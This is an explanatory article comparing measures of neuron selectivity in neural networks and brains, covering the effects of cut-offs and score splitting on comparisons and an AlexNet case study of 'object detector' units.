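# Comparing measures of neuron selectivity: continuous scores, counts above a cut-off, and why findings fail to transfer

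## What selectivity is and how it is measured

Selectivity is the degree to which a single neuron responds more to one kind of input than to others. The term comes from neuroscience, where recordings from single cells in the visual cortex showed that some cells respond to simple patterns and others, at later stages, to complex ones. Researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks, where they can record every neuron and present far more images than they could show an animal. They have not settled on one way to measure it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same neurons in one image classifier, and some measures gave scores near the top of the scale where others gave scores near the bottom.

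An artificial neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. An image classifier ends in one output for each class, or category in the data set's labels, such as "school bus" or "Monarch butterfly". Many of these studies use ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. The disputes about selectivity concern the hidden layers between the image and the output, where designers don't assign neurons to classes.

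What counts as one unit depends on the network. In a convolutional network, a layer applies each learned filter at many positions in the image, so each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel or feature map. Most studies treat the whole channel as one unit, and many then have to reduce the grid to a single number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) use the average in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. If a channel is 10 at one position of a ten-by-ten grid and 0 elsewhere, its average activation is 0.1, while its maximum is 10. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any single number that a network computes from its input as a unit, including weighted combinations of neurons. For a neuron in a brain, the firing rate takes the place of the activation.

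### One unit across many inputs, many units for one input

Selectivity is how unevenly one unit responds across a set of images, whereas population sparseness is how unevenly a set of units responds to one image. *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* (Pehlevan and Sompolinsky, 2014) defines an index from 0 to 1 for each. The selectivity index reaches 1 when a neuron responds to only one stimulus, and the sparseness index reaches 1 when all neurons but one stay silent.

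A population can respond sparsely to every stimulus even when none of its active units is selective. If 99 of 100 units never respond and the other responds equally to every stimulus, the response to each stimulus is as sparse as it can be, but the only active unit has no selectivity. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports a less extreme case in rats. Only a small fraction of neurons responded vigorously to any given tone, although the neurons were broadly tuned. Half of the cells did not respond to any of the simple sounds, and the responses of the others were often brief and weak.

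Whether selectivity and population sparseness agree in a given brain area has to be measured. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* describes conflicting results for monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage in visual object recognition. Franco and colleagues concluded that the two were identical there, and Lehky and colleagues disagreed. Physiologists who could record only one cell at a time used to infer population sparseness from the selectivity of individual cells. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* measured population sparseness directly in awake macaques and found it comparable to selectivity. But only about 0.5 percent of the cells reached half of their maximal response to a given image, a sparser code than single-cell recordings had predicted.

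The share of neurons that respond to anything at all is also a separate quantity. In *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, both that share and the selectivity of the cells rose during active vision. These results don't conflict, because the share of responsive neurons is not the same as population sparseness.

### Measures that start from averages

The measures are easier to compare using a hypothetical unit, tested on a data set of ten classes with 100 images each. The unit's activation is 10 for ten images of class A, 0 for the other 90 images in that class, and 0.1 for each of the 900 images from the other classes.

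The class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience, compares the mean activation for the favoured class with the mean for all the others:

index = (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest)

Here μ_A is 1.0, because ten activations of 10 spread over 100 images average to 1, and μ_rest is 0.1, so the index is 0.9 / 1.1, or 0.82. Gale and colleagues call the same quantity CCMAS, for class-conditional mean activation selectivity. With non-negative activations, it runs from 0, when all classes have the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much the activation reveals about the class, whichever class that is.

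The scale of the index is easy to misread. If the mean response to the favoured class is r times the mean response to the rest, the index equals (r − 1) / (r + 1), and solving for r gives

r = (1 + index) / (1 − index)

An index of 1/3 therefore means twice the response, 0.5 means three times and 0.9 means nineteen times. The ratio rises faster near the top of the scale. It grows from 1.2 to 1.5 between 0.1 and 0.2, and from 19 to 39 between 0.90 and 0.95. A difference of 0.05 between two networks can be small or large, depending on where on the scale it falls. The invented unit, at 0.82, responds ten times as strongly to class A as to the rest.

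Negative activations break the formula because they can bring the denominator close to zero. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) applies the index to ranges of distance instead of classes and uses absolute values to avoid this problem. It also calculates the index expected from a unit that responds at random. This baseline is above zero because the favoured class is defined as the one with the highest mean, even if only by chance.

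Other formulas have nearly the same name. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) also defines a "class selectivity index". It uses the N images that most activate a neuron, at most 100 of them and, in the plotted results, only those above 70 percent of the neuron's maximum activation. M is the smallest number of classes that together account for a fixed share of that activation, and the index is (N − M) / (N − 1). For the invented unit, N is 10 and M is 1, so the index is 1.0, its maximum. *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain* (Logerot, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compares a neuron's responses to two songs, A and B, with a "selectivity index" of the form A / (A + B). This index is 0.5, not 0, when the responses are equal, and 0.91 when A is ten times B.

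None of these ratios registers how much the responses vary from one image to the next. D-prime, a measure from signal-detection theory, divides the difference between the means by the typical spread around them:

d′ = (μ_A − μ_rest) / √((σ_A² + σ_rest²) / 2)

where σ is the standard deviation. The activations of the invented unit within class A are either 10 or 0, which makes σ_A equal to 3, and σ_rest is 0. D-prime is 0.9 / 2.12, or 0.42, which is small: the gap between the means is less than half the typical spread. As Logerot and colleagues point out, d-prime in turn gives no information about how strong the responses are. Doubling every activation leaves it unchanged.

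Papers use different denominators for d-prime, so published values need checking before they are compared. Logerot and colleagues multiply the numerator by 2 and divide by the square root of the summed variances. This makes d-prime 1.41 times as large, so the invented unit would score 0.60. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) divides by the average of the two spreads. If the spreads are standard deviations, the invented unit also scores 0.60, although the two versions would give different values for most units.

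Lifetime sparseness does without a favoured class. It measures how unevenly a unit's responses r₁ to rₙ are distributed over n stimuli:

S = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/n)

The value is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when a single stimulus produces all of the response. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* credits the formula to Vinje and Gallant and uses it to calculate both lifetime sparseness, from one unit's responses to n stimuli, and population sparseness, from the responses of n units to one stimulus. The measure works with any kind of stimulus, which is one reason *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* uses it, but it does not show which stimuli drive the unit.

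One of the invented unit's ten class means is 1.0 and the other nine are 0.1. The square of their mean is 0.036 and the mean of their squares is 0.109, which gives an S of 0.74. If S were computed over the 1,000 individual images instead, it would be 0.97, so a lifetime sparseness value means little unless the reader knows what the n stimuli were.

Sparseness, too, refers to several quantities. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* omits the division by 1 − 1/n, which lowers the maximum to 0.9 for ten stimuli and the invented unit's score to 0.67. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* defines sparseness as the variance divided by the squared mean. This measure can exceed 1, and the invented unit would score 2.0. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* uses kurtosis, which reflects how heavy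 the tails of the response distribution are.

### Measures that start from single images

In this literature, a unit's precision is the share of its most strongly activating images that belong to one class. According to Gale and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2015, using the top 60 images and human raters who labelled what the images had in common. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the unit's precision was 50/60, or 0.83. The ten images that most strongly activate the invented unit all belong to class A, so its top-ten precision is 1.0. The calculation leaves out members of the class that fail to activate the unit.

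Papers differ in which quantity they call "precision" and which they call "recall", and Oikarinen and colleagues explain why. If one treats the unit as a classifier that tries to detect the class, the share of its strong activations that fall on the class is its precision. If one instead treats the class label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, the same share is the recall. Oikarinen and colleagues use the second convention, so their recall is what Zhou and colleagues call precision.

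They illustrate the difference between the two fractions with an imaginary unit that is active for pets, tested on six images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every image that activates the unit shows a pet, and therefore an animal, so precision in Zhou's sense is perfect both for "pet" and for "animal", which is too broad. The converse fraction, the share of a label's images that activate the unit, is perfect for "pet" but also for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow.

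Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from outside the class does. For the invented unit, the highest activation from an outside image is 0.1, and 10 of the 100 images of class A exceed it, so the score is 0.10. A score of 1 means that every image of the class activates the unit more than any other image does, and Gale and colleagues call such a unit localist. The measure is so strict that one image from another class that strongly activates the unit, or one wrong label, can lower a score from near 1 to 0.

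A unit's maximum informedness is the highest value of informedness over all classes and all possible activation thresholds. Informedness is recall (the share of the class above the threshold) plus specificity (the share of all other images below it) minus 1. At a threshold of 5, for example, the invented unit has a recall of 0.10 for class A and a specificity of 1, so its informedness is 0.10. No other threshold gives a higher value. Oddly, class B reaches the same value. All of its images have an activation of 0.1, so a threshold just below that gives a recall of 1. The 90 silent images of class A give a specificity of 90/900, or 0.10, so informedness is again 0.10.

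Informedness does not account for how rare a class is, because specificity is a share of the images outside the class. In a dataset of 1,000 equally large classes, a unit with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for one class has an informedness of 0.85. But for every 90 images of that class above the threshold, about 5,000 images from other classes are also above it, so 98 percent of the images that activate the unit are false alarms.

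The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, uses all thresholds at once. The ROC curve plots the share of the class above a threshold against the share of other images above it as the threshold moves. The area under it has a simple reading:

AUC = P(a_A > a_rest) + ½ P(a_A = a_rest)

The AUC is the probability that a random image of the class activates the unit more than a random image from outside it, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5. In the invented unit, ten class images produce a higher activation than every outside image and the other 90 produce a lower one, so the AUC is 0.10, far below chance. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses AUC alongside mean activation because a neuron with a high mean for its label may also respond strongly to many other things.

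*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of neurons in protein language models, assigns each neuron to the concept with the highest AUC. Where a neuron's activations for a concept are mostly negative, it uses 1 − AUC instead. This substitution would not apply to class A in the present example, since no activation is negative. The unit would be labelled with one of the nine other classes, each of which has an AUC of 0.54.

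AUC depends only on the order of the activations, and it often stays high when a label is too narrow. A unit that responds to dogs in general will also have a high AUC for poodles, because poodles outrank nearly everything that is not a dog. When Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of the correct labels at random, the AUC of the unit as a classifier fell noticeably for only 53 percent of units.

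All of these scores discard the position of the object in the image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, keep it. They use images in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. They enlarge a channel's grid to the size of the image, keep the regions where the activation exceeds a threshold, and compare these with the marked regions by intersection over union:

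IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one)

with both pixel counts summed over the data set. The score takes no account of how far an activation exceeds the threshold, and a unit that responds to something absent from the labels scores badly however consistent it is. The invented unit has no grid, but one can compute the fraction over whole images. Ten images are both in class A and strongly active, and 100 are at least one of the two, so the IoU is 0.10.

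IoU and AUC can give different best labels for the same unit. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) shows a scene-classifier channel whose best label is "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC, although a high score on one measure generally goes with a high score on the other.

### Why the scores of one unit differ

| Measure | Invented unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
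| Class selectivity index | 0.82 | variation within a class |
| D-prime | 0.42 | the strength of the responses |
| Lifetime sparseness, class means | 0.74 | which class drives the unit |
| Precision, ten strongest images | 1.0 | class members that do not activate the unit |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0.10 | everything below the strongest outside image |
| Maximum informedness | 0.10 | the rarity of the class |
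| Area under the ROC curve | 0.10 | the size of the differences |
| Intersection over union, whole images | 0.10 | how far an activation exceeds the threshold |

Ten images produce all of the high scores. They fill the top ten places, and they alone raise the mean of class A from 0 to 1. The mean does not show that the other 90 images contributed nothing. A second unit that gives exactly 1 for every image of class A and 0.1 for everything else detects the class perfectly, whereas the first unit misses 90 percent of it. Yet both have the same class selectivity index (0.82), lifetime sparseness over class means (0.74) and top-ten precision (1.0). The second unit's recall at perfect precision, maximum informedness and AUC are all 1.0, and its d-prime is unbounded because the spread is zero.

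The AUC of 0.10 depends on the gap between activations of 0 and 0.1, which is a hundredth of the unit's range. If the images outside class A also gave 0, the 90 class A images that give 0 would tie with them, and the AUC would rise to 0.55. The class selectivity index would rise to 1.0, while recall at perfect precision and maximum informedness would stay at 0.10.

An image that produces an activation of 10 is certain to belong to class A, but the probability that an image of class A activates the unit is only 0.1. Precision is a reasonable measure of what a strong activation indicates. Calling the unit a detector of class A is a claim about the second probability, and precision and the class selectivity index are weak evidence for that claim.

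### Thresholds, cut-offs and counts

An activation threshold is the response above which a unit counts as active, and a cut-off is the selectivity score above which it counts as selective. Bau and colleagues use both. They set the activation threshold separately for each unit, so that only 0.5 percent of its activations over all images and positions exceed it. They then call the unit a detector of a concept if its IoU for that concept exceeds a cut-off of 0.04.

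Moving the activation threshold changes the score. If precision were measured over the 60 strongest images instead of the ten strongest, the 50 added images would each have an activation of 0.1 and none would be from class A, so the invented unit's precision for that class would fall from 1.0 to 0.17. The cut-off is applied to the finished score, so moving it can change only whether the unit counts as a detector. With the cut-off of 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues chose for precision, the unit is a detector when precision is measured over ten images but not when it is measured over 60.

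*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 IoU cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. The activation threshold partly explains it, because it limits the IoU a unit can reach. If the active region covers 0.5 percent of all pixels and a concept covers 5 percent, their overlap cannot exceed a tenth of the concept, so even a perfect unit scores about 0.10 at most. This bound is rough because Bau and colleagues sum only over images with labels of the concept's kind. An IoU of 0.04 is therefore a stronger match than it looks when the concept is large, though still a weak one when it is small.

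A selectivity score describes a single unit, while a count describes a layer or a network and requires a cut-off. Studies also differ in what they count. Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector, so ten lamp detectors add one to their total. Other studies count the units that pass the cut-off, or report them as a share of the units examined.

A network can have a larger share of selective neurons than another but lower selectivity scores. *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) used statistical criteria to identify neurons selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words in two networks of similar structure: ResNet, trained on images alone, and a version of CLIP, trained on images with text. CLIP had the larger share of category-selective neurons, but they were less selective than ResNet's.

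## What a cut-off does to a comparison

A researcher can summarise a network's selectivity scores by their mean or by the share of units above a cut-off. The mean depends on the size of every score, whereas the share depends only on which scores are above the cut-off. Two networks can therefore be close on one summary and far apart on the other, and the network with the higher mean can even have the smaller share above the cut-off. This can happen when scores follow a bell curve, without any measurement error or unusual units.

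### The same networks at different cut-offs

Suppose that three invented networks have normally distributed scores. Network 1 has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation (spread) of 0.1. Network 2 has the same spread and a slightly higher mean, 0.55. Network 3 has a lower mean, 0.40, and twice the spread, 0.2. The share of units above a cut-off c is

share = 1 − Φ((c − μ) / σ)

where μ is the mean, σ is the spread and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. In network 1, a cut-off of 0.75 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.62 percent of the units exceed it. The table gives the number of units above four cut-offs, per million units.

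| Cut-off | Network 1 (mean 0.50, spread 0.1) | Network 2 (mean 0.55, spread 0.1) | Network 3 (mean 0.40, spread 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 691,000 | 309,000 |
| 0.6 | 159,000 | 309,000 | 159,000 |
| 0.75 | 6,200 | 22,800 | 40,100 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 233 | 6,200 |

Network 2 has 1.4 times as many units as network 1 above 0.5, 3.7 times as many above 0.75 and about 7 times as many above 0.9. The networks are the same in every row, and their means differ by 0.05. The ratio grows because a normal curve falls proportionally faster further into its tail, so the same small shift changes the count there by a larger factor. The gap in percentage points shrinks, from 19 at 0.5 to 1.7 at 0.75 and 0.02 at 0.9. A paper using the 0.9 cut-off could therefore truthfully report either a difference of about sevenfold or a difference of 0.02 percentage points.

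Real layers have far fewer than a million units. In a layer of 1,000 units, the expected counts above 0.75 are 6 and 23, and both networks would usually have none above 0.9.

Network 3 has a lower mean than network 1 and fewer units above 0.5. At 0.6 the two are level. Above 0.75, network 3 has more than six times as many units, and above 0.9 nearly 200 times as many. The ranking reverses where the cut-off is the same number of standard deviations above both means:

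c = (μ₁σ₃ − μ₃σ₁) / (σ₃ − σ₁) = (0.50 × 0.2 − 0.40 × 0.1) / (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.6

For any two normal distributions with different spreads, the ranking reverses at exactly one cut-off. Beyond it, the network with the wider spread has more units above the cut-off, whatever its mean. If the spreads are equal, the ranking never reverses, which is why network 2 leads network 1 in every row. Real scores are rarely normal. A normal distribution would put about 2 percent of network 3's scores below 0, for example, which the class selectivity index does not allow. The curves for real scores may therefore cross more than once or not at all.

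In psychology, a tail ratio is the ratio between two groups' shares above the same cut-off. Voracek, Mohr and Hagmann (2013), in *On the Importance of Tail Ratios for Psychological Science*, point out that a small difference in means, or a difference in variance alone, can produce a marked imbalance in the tails. School testing has the same problem. An Education Week blog (2008) reports that eighth-graders' average score on New York State's English test rose while the share of proficient students fell by 0.9 percentage points. It adds that passing rates can jump when a few students gain just enough points to clear the cut-off. The American Institutes for Research (2021) warn that the share of proficient students can mislead about both trends and gaps between groups, especially when scores are not normally distributed, which they say is usually the case.

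### Cut-offs that depend on the amount of data

Many studies, particularly of brains, use a significance test as the cut-off. They call a neuron selective if its responses to two classes differ by more than chance would usually produce. With n trials per class (a trial being one presentation of a stimulus), the test statistic for a difference between two means is

t = d′ × √(n / 2)

A neuron with a d-prime of 0.2 has a t of 1.0 with 50 trials per class and 2.8 with 400. The conventional 5 percent test requires a t of about 2 in either direction, so the neuron would fail the test in the shorter experiment and pass it in the longer one, even though it responds the same way in both.

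Solving for d-prime gives the test's cut-off, which is about 0.39 with 50 trials and 0.14 with 400. Halving the cut-off takes four times as many trials. With enough trials, every neuron whose mean responses differ at all will count as selective. Even if no neuron is selective, about 5 percent will pass, so the baseline for the share of neurons that pass is 5 percent rather than zero.

The effect on a whole population can be large. Suppose the true d-primes of a set of neurons are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, where the sign indicates which of the two classes a neuron favours. With 50 trials per class, about 17 percent of the neurons would pass the test. With 400, about 51 percent would. The mean size of the measured d-primes, ignoring their signs, would fall from 0.23 to 0.17, because noise pushes measured values away from zero and there is more noise with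 fewer trials. Neither summary is therefore safe to compare across recordings with different numbers of trials. Two laboratories looking at the same pair of recordings could disagree about which was more selective if one counted the neurons that passed and the other averaged the sizes of the d-primes.

*Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (Sederberg and Nemenman, 2019) shows how widely the share of neurons counted as selective can vary even when the number of trials is fixed. Sederberg and Nemenman simulated networks to test whether selectivity that others had found in the parietal cortex of mice during a decision task could arise without specific wiring. Each network had 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons, and any two neurons had a 20 percent chance of being connected. The input was a train of irregularly timed pulses, averaging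 either 8 or 16 per second, with 400 trials at each rate. The researchers scaled the pulses so that the network's average activity was the same at both rates.

They measured each neuron's choice selectivity as the distance between 0.5 and its AUC for separating fast trials from slow ones. To set the cut-off, they repeatedly shuffled the trial labels and recalculated the AUC, then called a neuron selective if its real AUC lay outside the middle 95 percent of the shuffled values. Across 14 networks built the same way but with different random connections, mean choice selectivity ranged from 0.02 to 0.07, and the share of selective neurons from 0.14 to 0.82.

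The means seem to span a narrow range, from 0.02 to 0.07, partly because the scale ends at 0.5. The largest mean is still 3.5 times the smallest, while the largest share, 0.82, is about six times the smallest, 0.14. In the journal version, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020) double the score so that it runs from 0 to 1. The means then range from 0.04 to 0.14, and the shares don't change.

Even so, the shares vary more than the means, largely because of where the cut-off falls. The standard error of an AUC in the simulation is 0.02, which places the cut-off about 0.04 from 0.5. Mean choice selectivity in the average network is also 0.04, so many neurons lie close to the cut-off and a modest change in the scores moves many of them across it. If the AUCs in a network were normally distributed around 0.5, a mean selectivity of 0.02 would put about 11 percent of neurons beyond the cut-off, and a mean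 of 0.07 would put about 65 percent beyond it. This rough calculation reproduces most of the simulated range. With 50 trials of each kind, the cut-off would be about 0.11 from 0.5, and most neurons would fall short of it.

The same crowding affects a second result. When Sederberg and Nemenman changed the pulse rates to 10 and 20 per second, an average of 22 percent of neurons switched between selective and non-selective. They treat this as a testable prediction that the set of selective neurons in a randomly connected network should change with the task. Some of these neurons would probably have switched in a repeat of the original task too, because the measurement error is half the distance from 0.5 to the cut-off.

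The simulated networks were untrained and had no built-in groups of selective neurons, yet on average about 35 percent of their neurons passed the test. Their mean choice selectivity was 0.04, only slightly below the 0.05 to 0.08 reported from mice. A high share of significant results is therefore evidence that many neurons' activity differs between the two kinds of trial, but not that the circuit has neurons dedicated to telling them apart.

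### What splitting a score costs

Statisticians call the replacement of a continuous score by two categories dichotomisation, and most of those who have written about it advise against it. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much information it discards. Suppose that a unit's selectivity is correlated with the damage to the network's accuracy when a researcher silences the unit, and that both quantities are normally distributed. If the researcher records only whether each unit is above a cut-off, the correlation r shrinks to e × r, where

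e = h / √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of units above the cut-off and h is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The loss is smallest when the cut-off is at the mean, where e is 0.80. The share of the variation in damage that selectivity accounts for is the square of the correlation, so it falls to 64 percent of its original value with a cut-off at the mean, 44 percent at one standard deviation above the mean, and 27 percent at 1.5 standard deviations above.

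A cut-off for selectivity can be far above the mean. In network 1, a cut-off of 0.75 is 2.5 standard deviations above it. By Cohen's formula, splitting the scores there leaves 5 percent of the explained variance, so a correlation of 0.30 would shrink to 0.07.

Cohen also expresses the effect of a cut-off as a loss of data. With 80 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, a significance test on the original scores detects the relation 78 percent of the time. Splitting the scores at the mean lowers this to 57 percent, the rate the original scores would give with 50 cases, so the split in effect discards 30 of the 80 cases.

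A cut-off also makes differences between networks harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between networks 1 and 2, a researcher would need about 60 units from each when comparing means, about 100 when comparing the shares of units above 0.5, and about 800 when comparing the shares above 0.75. The need for more units matters less in an artificial network, where researchers can measure every unit, than in a brain recording with a few hundred neurons.

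MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) explain in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* that a split treats cases just above and just below it as different in kind, and all cases on the same side as identical. With a cut-off of 0.75, units scoring 0.74 and 0.76 belong to different groups, while units scoring 0.76 and 0.99 belong to the same one.

Splitting can also create spurious effects. MacCallum and colleagues constructed a sample of 100 cases in which one variable predicted the outcome and a second, correlated with the first at 0.5, added nothing. A regression on the original scores correctly gave the redundant variable a coefficient of zero. When they split both variables at the median, the redundant one had a statistically significant effect. Splitting the useful variable had removed the differences within its high and low groups, and the redundant variable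 still carried some information about them. If selective units in a network also tend to be more active, a researcher who splits both properties could conclude that selectivity matters when only activity does.

A stronger result after splitting does not show that the split was a good idea. In simulated samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.10, MacCallum and colleagues found that a median split raised the observed correlation 41 percent of the time by chance. Anyone who tries several cut-offs and keeps the one with the clearest result is likely to be selecting partly for such chance increases. MacCallum and colleagues also warn about comparisons across studies. A median split puts the boundary in a different place in every sample, and even a fixed boundary produces different groups when the populations differ. In research on selective units, the cut-off sometimes also changes from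 one paper to the next.

MacCallum and colleagues accept two exceptions, both rare in their view. One is when a separate analysis has shown that the population consists of two distinct types and has located the boundary between them. For neurons, this would mean showing that the scores form two clusters before calling the upper one "detectors". If the scores form a single hump, the neurons called "detectors" are only part of a continuum.

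The other exception is a variable with many cases at one extreme value, such as cigarettes smoked per day, where non-smokers all score 0. Recall at perfect precision can also put many units at 0. Splitting the units into zero and non-zero recall separates those whose most strongly activating image is outside the class from those whose most strongly activating image is in it, and nobody has to choose a cut-off. The split still discards the difference between a recall of 0.01 and a recall of 1.

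Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, is slightly more permissive and accepts a split when a variable's distribution is highly skewed or its relation to another variable is nonlinear. Cohen, like MacCallum and colleagues, would instead fit a curve to a nonlinear relation. Their advice seems better for neurons, since a curve would show whether the relation changes suddenly at some level of selectivity, whereas a split assumes that it does.

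### When a count answers the question

The best argument for counting is that some claims are about a few extreme units, which a mean can hide. For example, if all 1,000 units in a layer score about 0.5 and training turns five of them into perfect detectors with a score of 1, the mean rises by 0.0025, a twentieth of the difference between networks 1 and 2. The median hardly changes, but the count above 0.9 goes from zero to five.

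Reporting the mean and the median together helps a little, because a gap between them shows that the distribution is skewed. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* reports a mean selectivity of 3.50 and a median of 1.88, measured by kurtosis, in recordings from 674 monkey neurons. Some neurons must have scored far above the typical one, but the two figures don't show how many or how high. Plotting the share of neurons above every possible cut-off would show both.

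One confirmed example is enough to show that a network contains localist units, whatever the average selectivity of its other units. The cut-off is also less arbitrary for this purpose than in most counts, because it is part of the definition of a localist unit. But a claim that one network is more selective than another concerns the whole distribution of selectivity, so a count at a single cut-off is weak evidence for it.

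The number of units examined also affects claims that a highly selective unit exists. If scores follow the distribution of network 1, a layer of 1,000 units has a 3 percent chance of containing at least one unit above 0.9, while a layer of 100,000 units has a 96 percent chance. A large network may therefore contain an extreme unit when a small one does not, even if the scores in both come from the same distribution.

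Noise produces extreme scores too. If an experimenter tested 1,000 neurons with no selectivity, using 50 trials per class, the highest measured d-prime would be about 0.65. Retesting the highest-scoring neurons on new trials would expose most of these false finds, because their scores would fall towards zero. An artificial network usually gives the same activation each time it receives the same image, but a unit can still score highly because of the particular images in the test set, so its score needs checking on new images.

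## One network, several measures: AlexNet

Several groups had reported highly selective units in the hidden layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, but they had not all used the same measure. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied the measures to the same units and images, so any disagreement between the scores had to come from the measures.

The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer, fc8, has one unit for each of the 1,000 classes. Gale and colleagues studied the three layers before it: conv5, with 256 channels, and fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 units each. They did not have time to analyse every unit, so they randomly sampled 233 units from conv5, 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7.

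They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet images through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. This selection probably raised the scores, because a misclassified butterfly would often have activated a butterfly unit only weakly.

None of the 5,210 sampled units was localist, whereas Bowers and colleagues had found localist letter units in small recurrent networks. The sample could have missed one, since a single localist unit in fc7 would have had a 45 percent chance of being left out. But even the best unit in the sample had a recall of only 0.08 at perfect precision, far below the 1 of a localist unit.

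### The class selectivity index with 1,000 classes

In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units (two-thirds) had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 (less than 1 percent) had a precision above 0.9.

The averages are just as far apart in an earlier analysis of AlexNet, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019). That analysis calculated precision over the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly, instead of 60.

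| Layer | Index, favoured class | Index, second class | Precision, 100 strongest images | Recall at perfect precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.10 | below 0.0025 |
| fc6 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.12 | below 0.0025 |
| fc7 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.15 | below 0.0025 |

All the measures were higher in the later layers. They agree that selectivity increases with depth and disagree about how selective any layer is.

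The index can also be computed for the class with the second-highest mean activation instead of the highest. The result is almost as high as the ordinary index, which is odd for a measure of how much a unit prefers one class. Unit fc7.0, for example, has an index of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activate it most strongly is orangutans, at 14 percent.

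The number of classes explains much of this. Suppose that a unit gives the same response to k out of C equally large classes and no response to the others. For each of the k classes,

index = (C − k) / (C + k − 2)

because the mean for "the rest" spreads the other k − 1 responses over C − 1 classes. With ten classes, a unit that responds equally to two of them has an index of 0.80. With 1,000 classes, the same unit has an index of 0.998, and a unit that responds equally to 53 classes still scores above 0.9. On ImageNet, then, an index above 0.9 shows that a unit responds weakly to most classes, but not that it prefers a single one. Unit fc7.0 fits this pattern: 0.81 is the index of a unit that responds equally to a little over 100 classes.

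The index can also be misleadingly low. In their 2019 paper, Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that responds strongly to every image but slightly more strongly to one class. If the activation is 0.9 for every image of that class and 0.8 for all other images, the index is only 0.06, although a threshold of 0.85 separates the class perfectly.

Morcos and colleagues could reply that they never offered the index as a full measure of the information in a unit. They pointed out its limits when they introduced it and got similar results with mutual information. They also left open whether their findings hold for units selective for visual features that are not classes. Some of their networks were trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so a unit that responds to several of them gets a much lower index. These points are a good defence of their experiments, but they don't justify reading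 a high index on ImageNet as a sign that a unit represents one class.

Versions of the index remain in use. *Feature contamination* (2024), a study of why neural networks fail to generalise, compares the mean for the favoured class with the mean for all classes, including the favoured one. If only one class activates a unit, the original index is 1, but this version gives (C − 1) / (C + 1) for C classes, which is 0.82 for ten classes.

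### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit fc6.1199 has a precision of 0.98, because 59 of its 60 strongest images show Monarch butterflies. Its class selectivity index is 0.92, so on average Monarch images activate the unit 24 times as strongly as other images. The unit passes the 0.75 cut-off for an object detector.

The image set contains 1,241 Monarch butterflies. Their activations cover the unit's whole range, from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39. The most common activation is 0, which occurs for 72 of the butterflies (5.8 percent). The 60 images that activate the unit most strongly include 59 of the 1,241 butterflies, so a threshold that admits only those 60 has a recall of 0.05.

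A lower threshold includes more Monarch butterflies but also more images of other things. At the threshold where the unit's informedness peaks, at 0.82, Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of over 99 percent, meaning the share of images above the threshold that are not Monarchs. In signal-detection theory, the term normally means the share of all non-Monarchs that are above the threshold. A reader who took the figure in that sense would conclude that nearly every image activates the unit, when about 83 percent of the images leave it at zero.

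The published counts put a limit on both quantities. The threshold must be above zero, since otherwise every image would pass it and informedness would be 0. The 72 silent butterflies therefore fall below the threshold, and recall is at most 1,169 / 1,241, or 0.942. Informedness equals recall minus the usual false alarm rate, so that rate is at most 0.942 − 0.82, or 0.122. There are 720,295 images from other classes, of which at most about 87,900 can be above the threshold. The share of wrong images above it is then

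wrong share = 87,900 / (87,900 + 1,169) = 0.987

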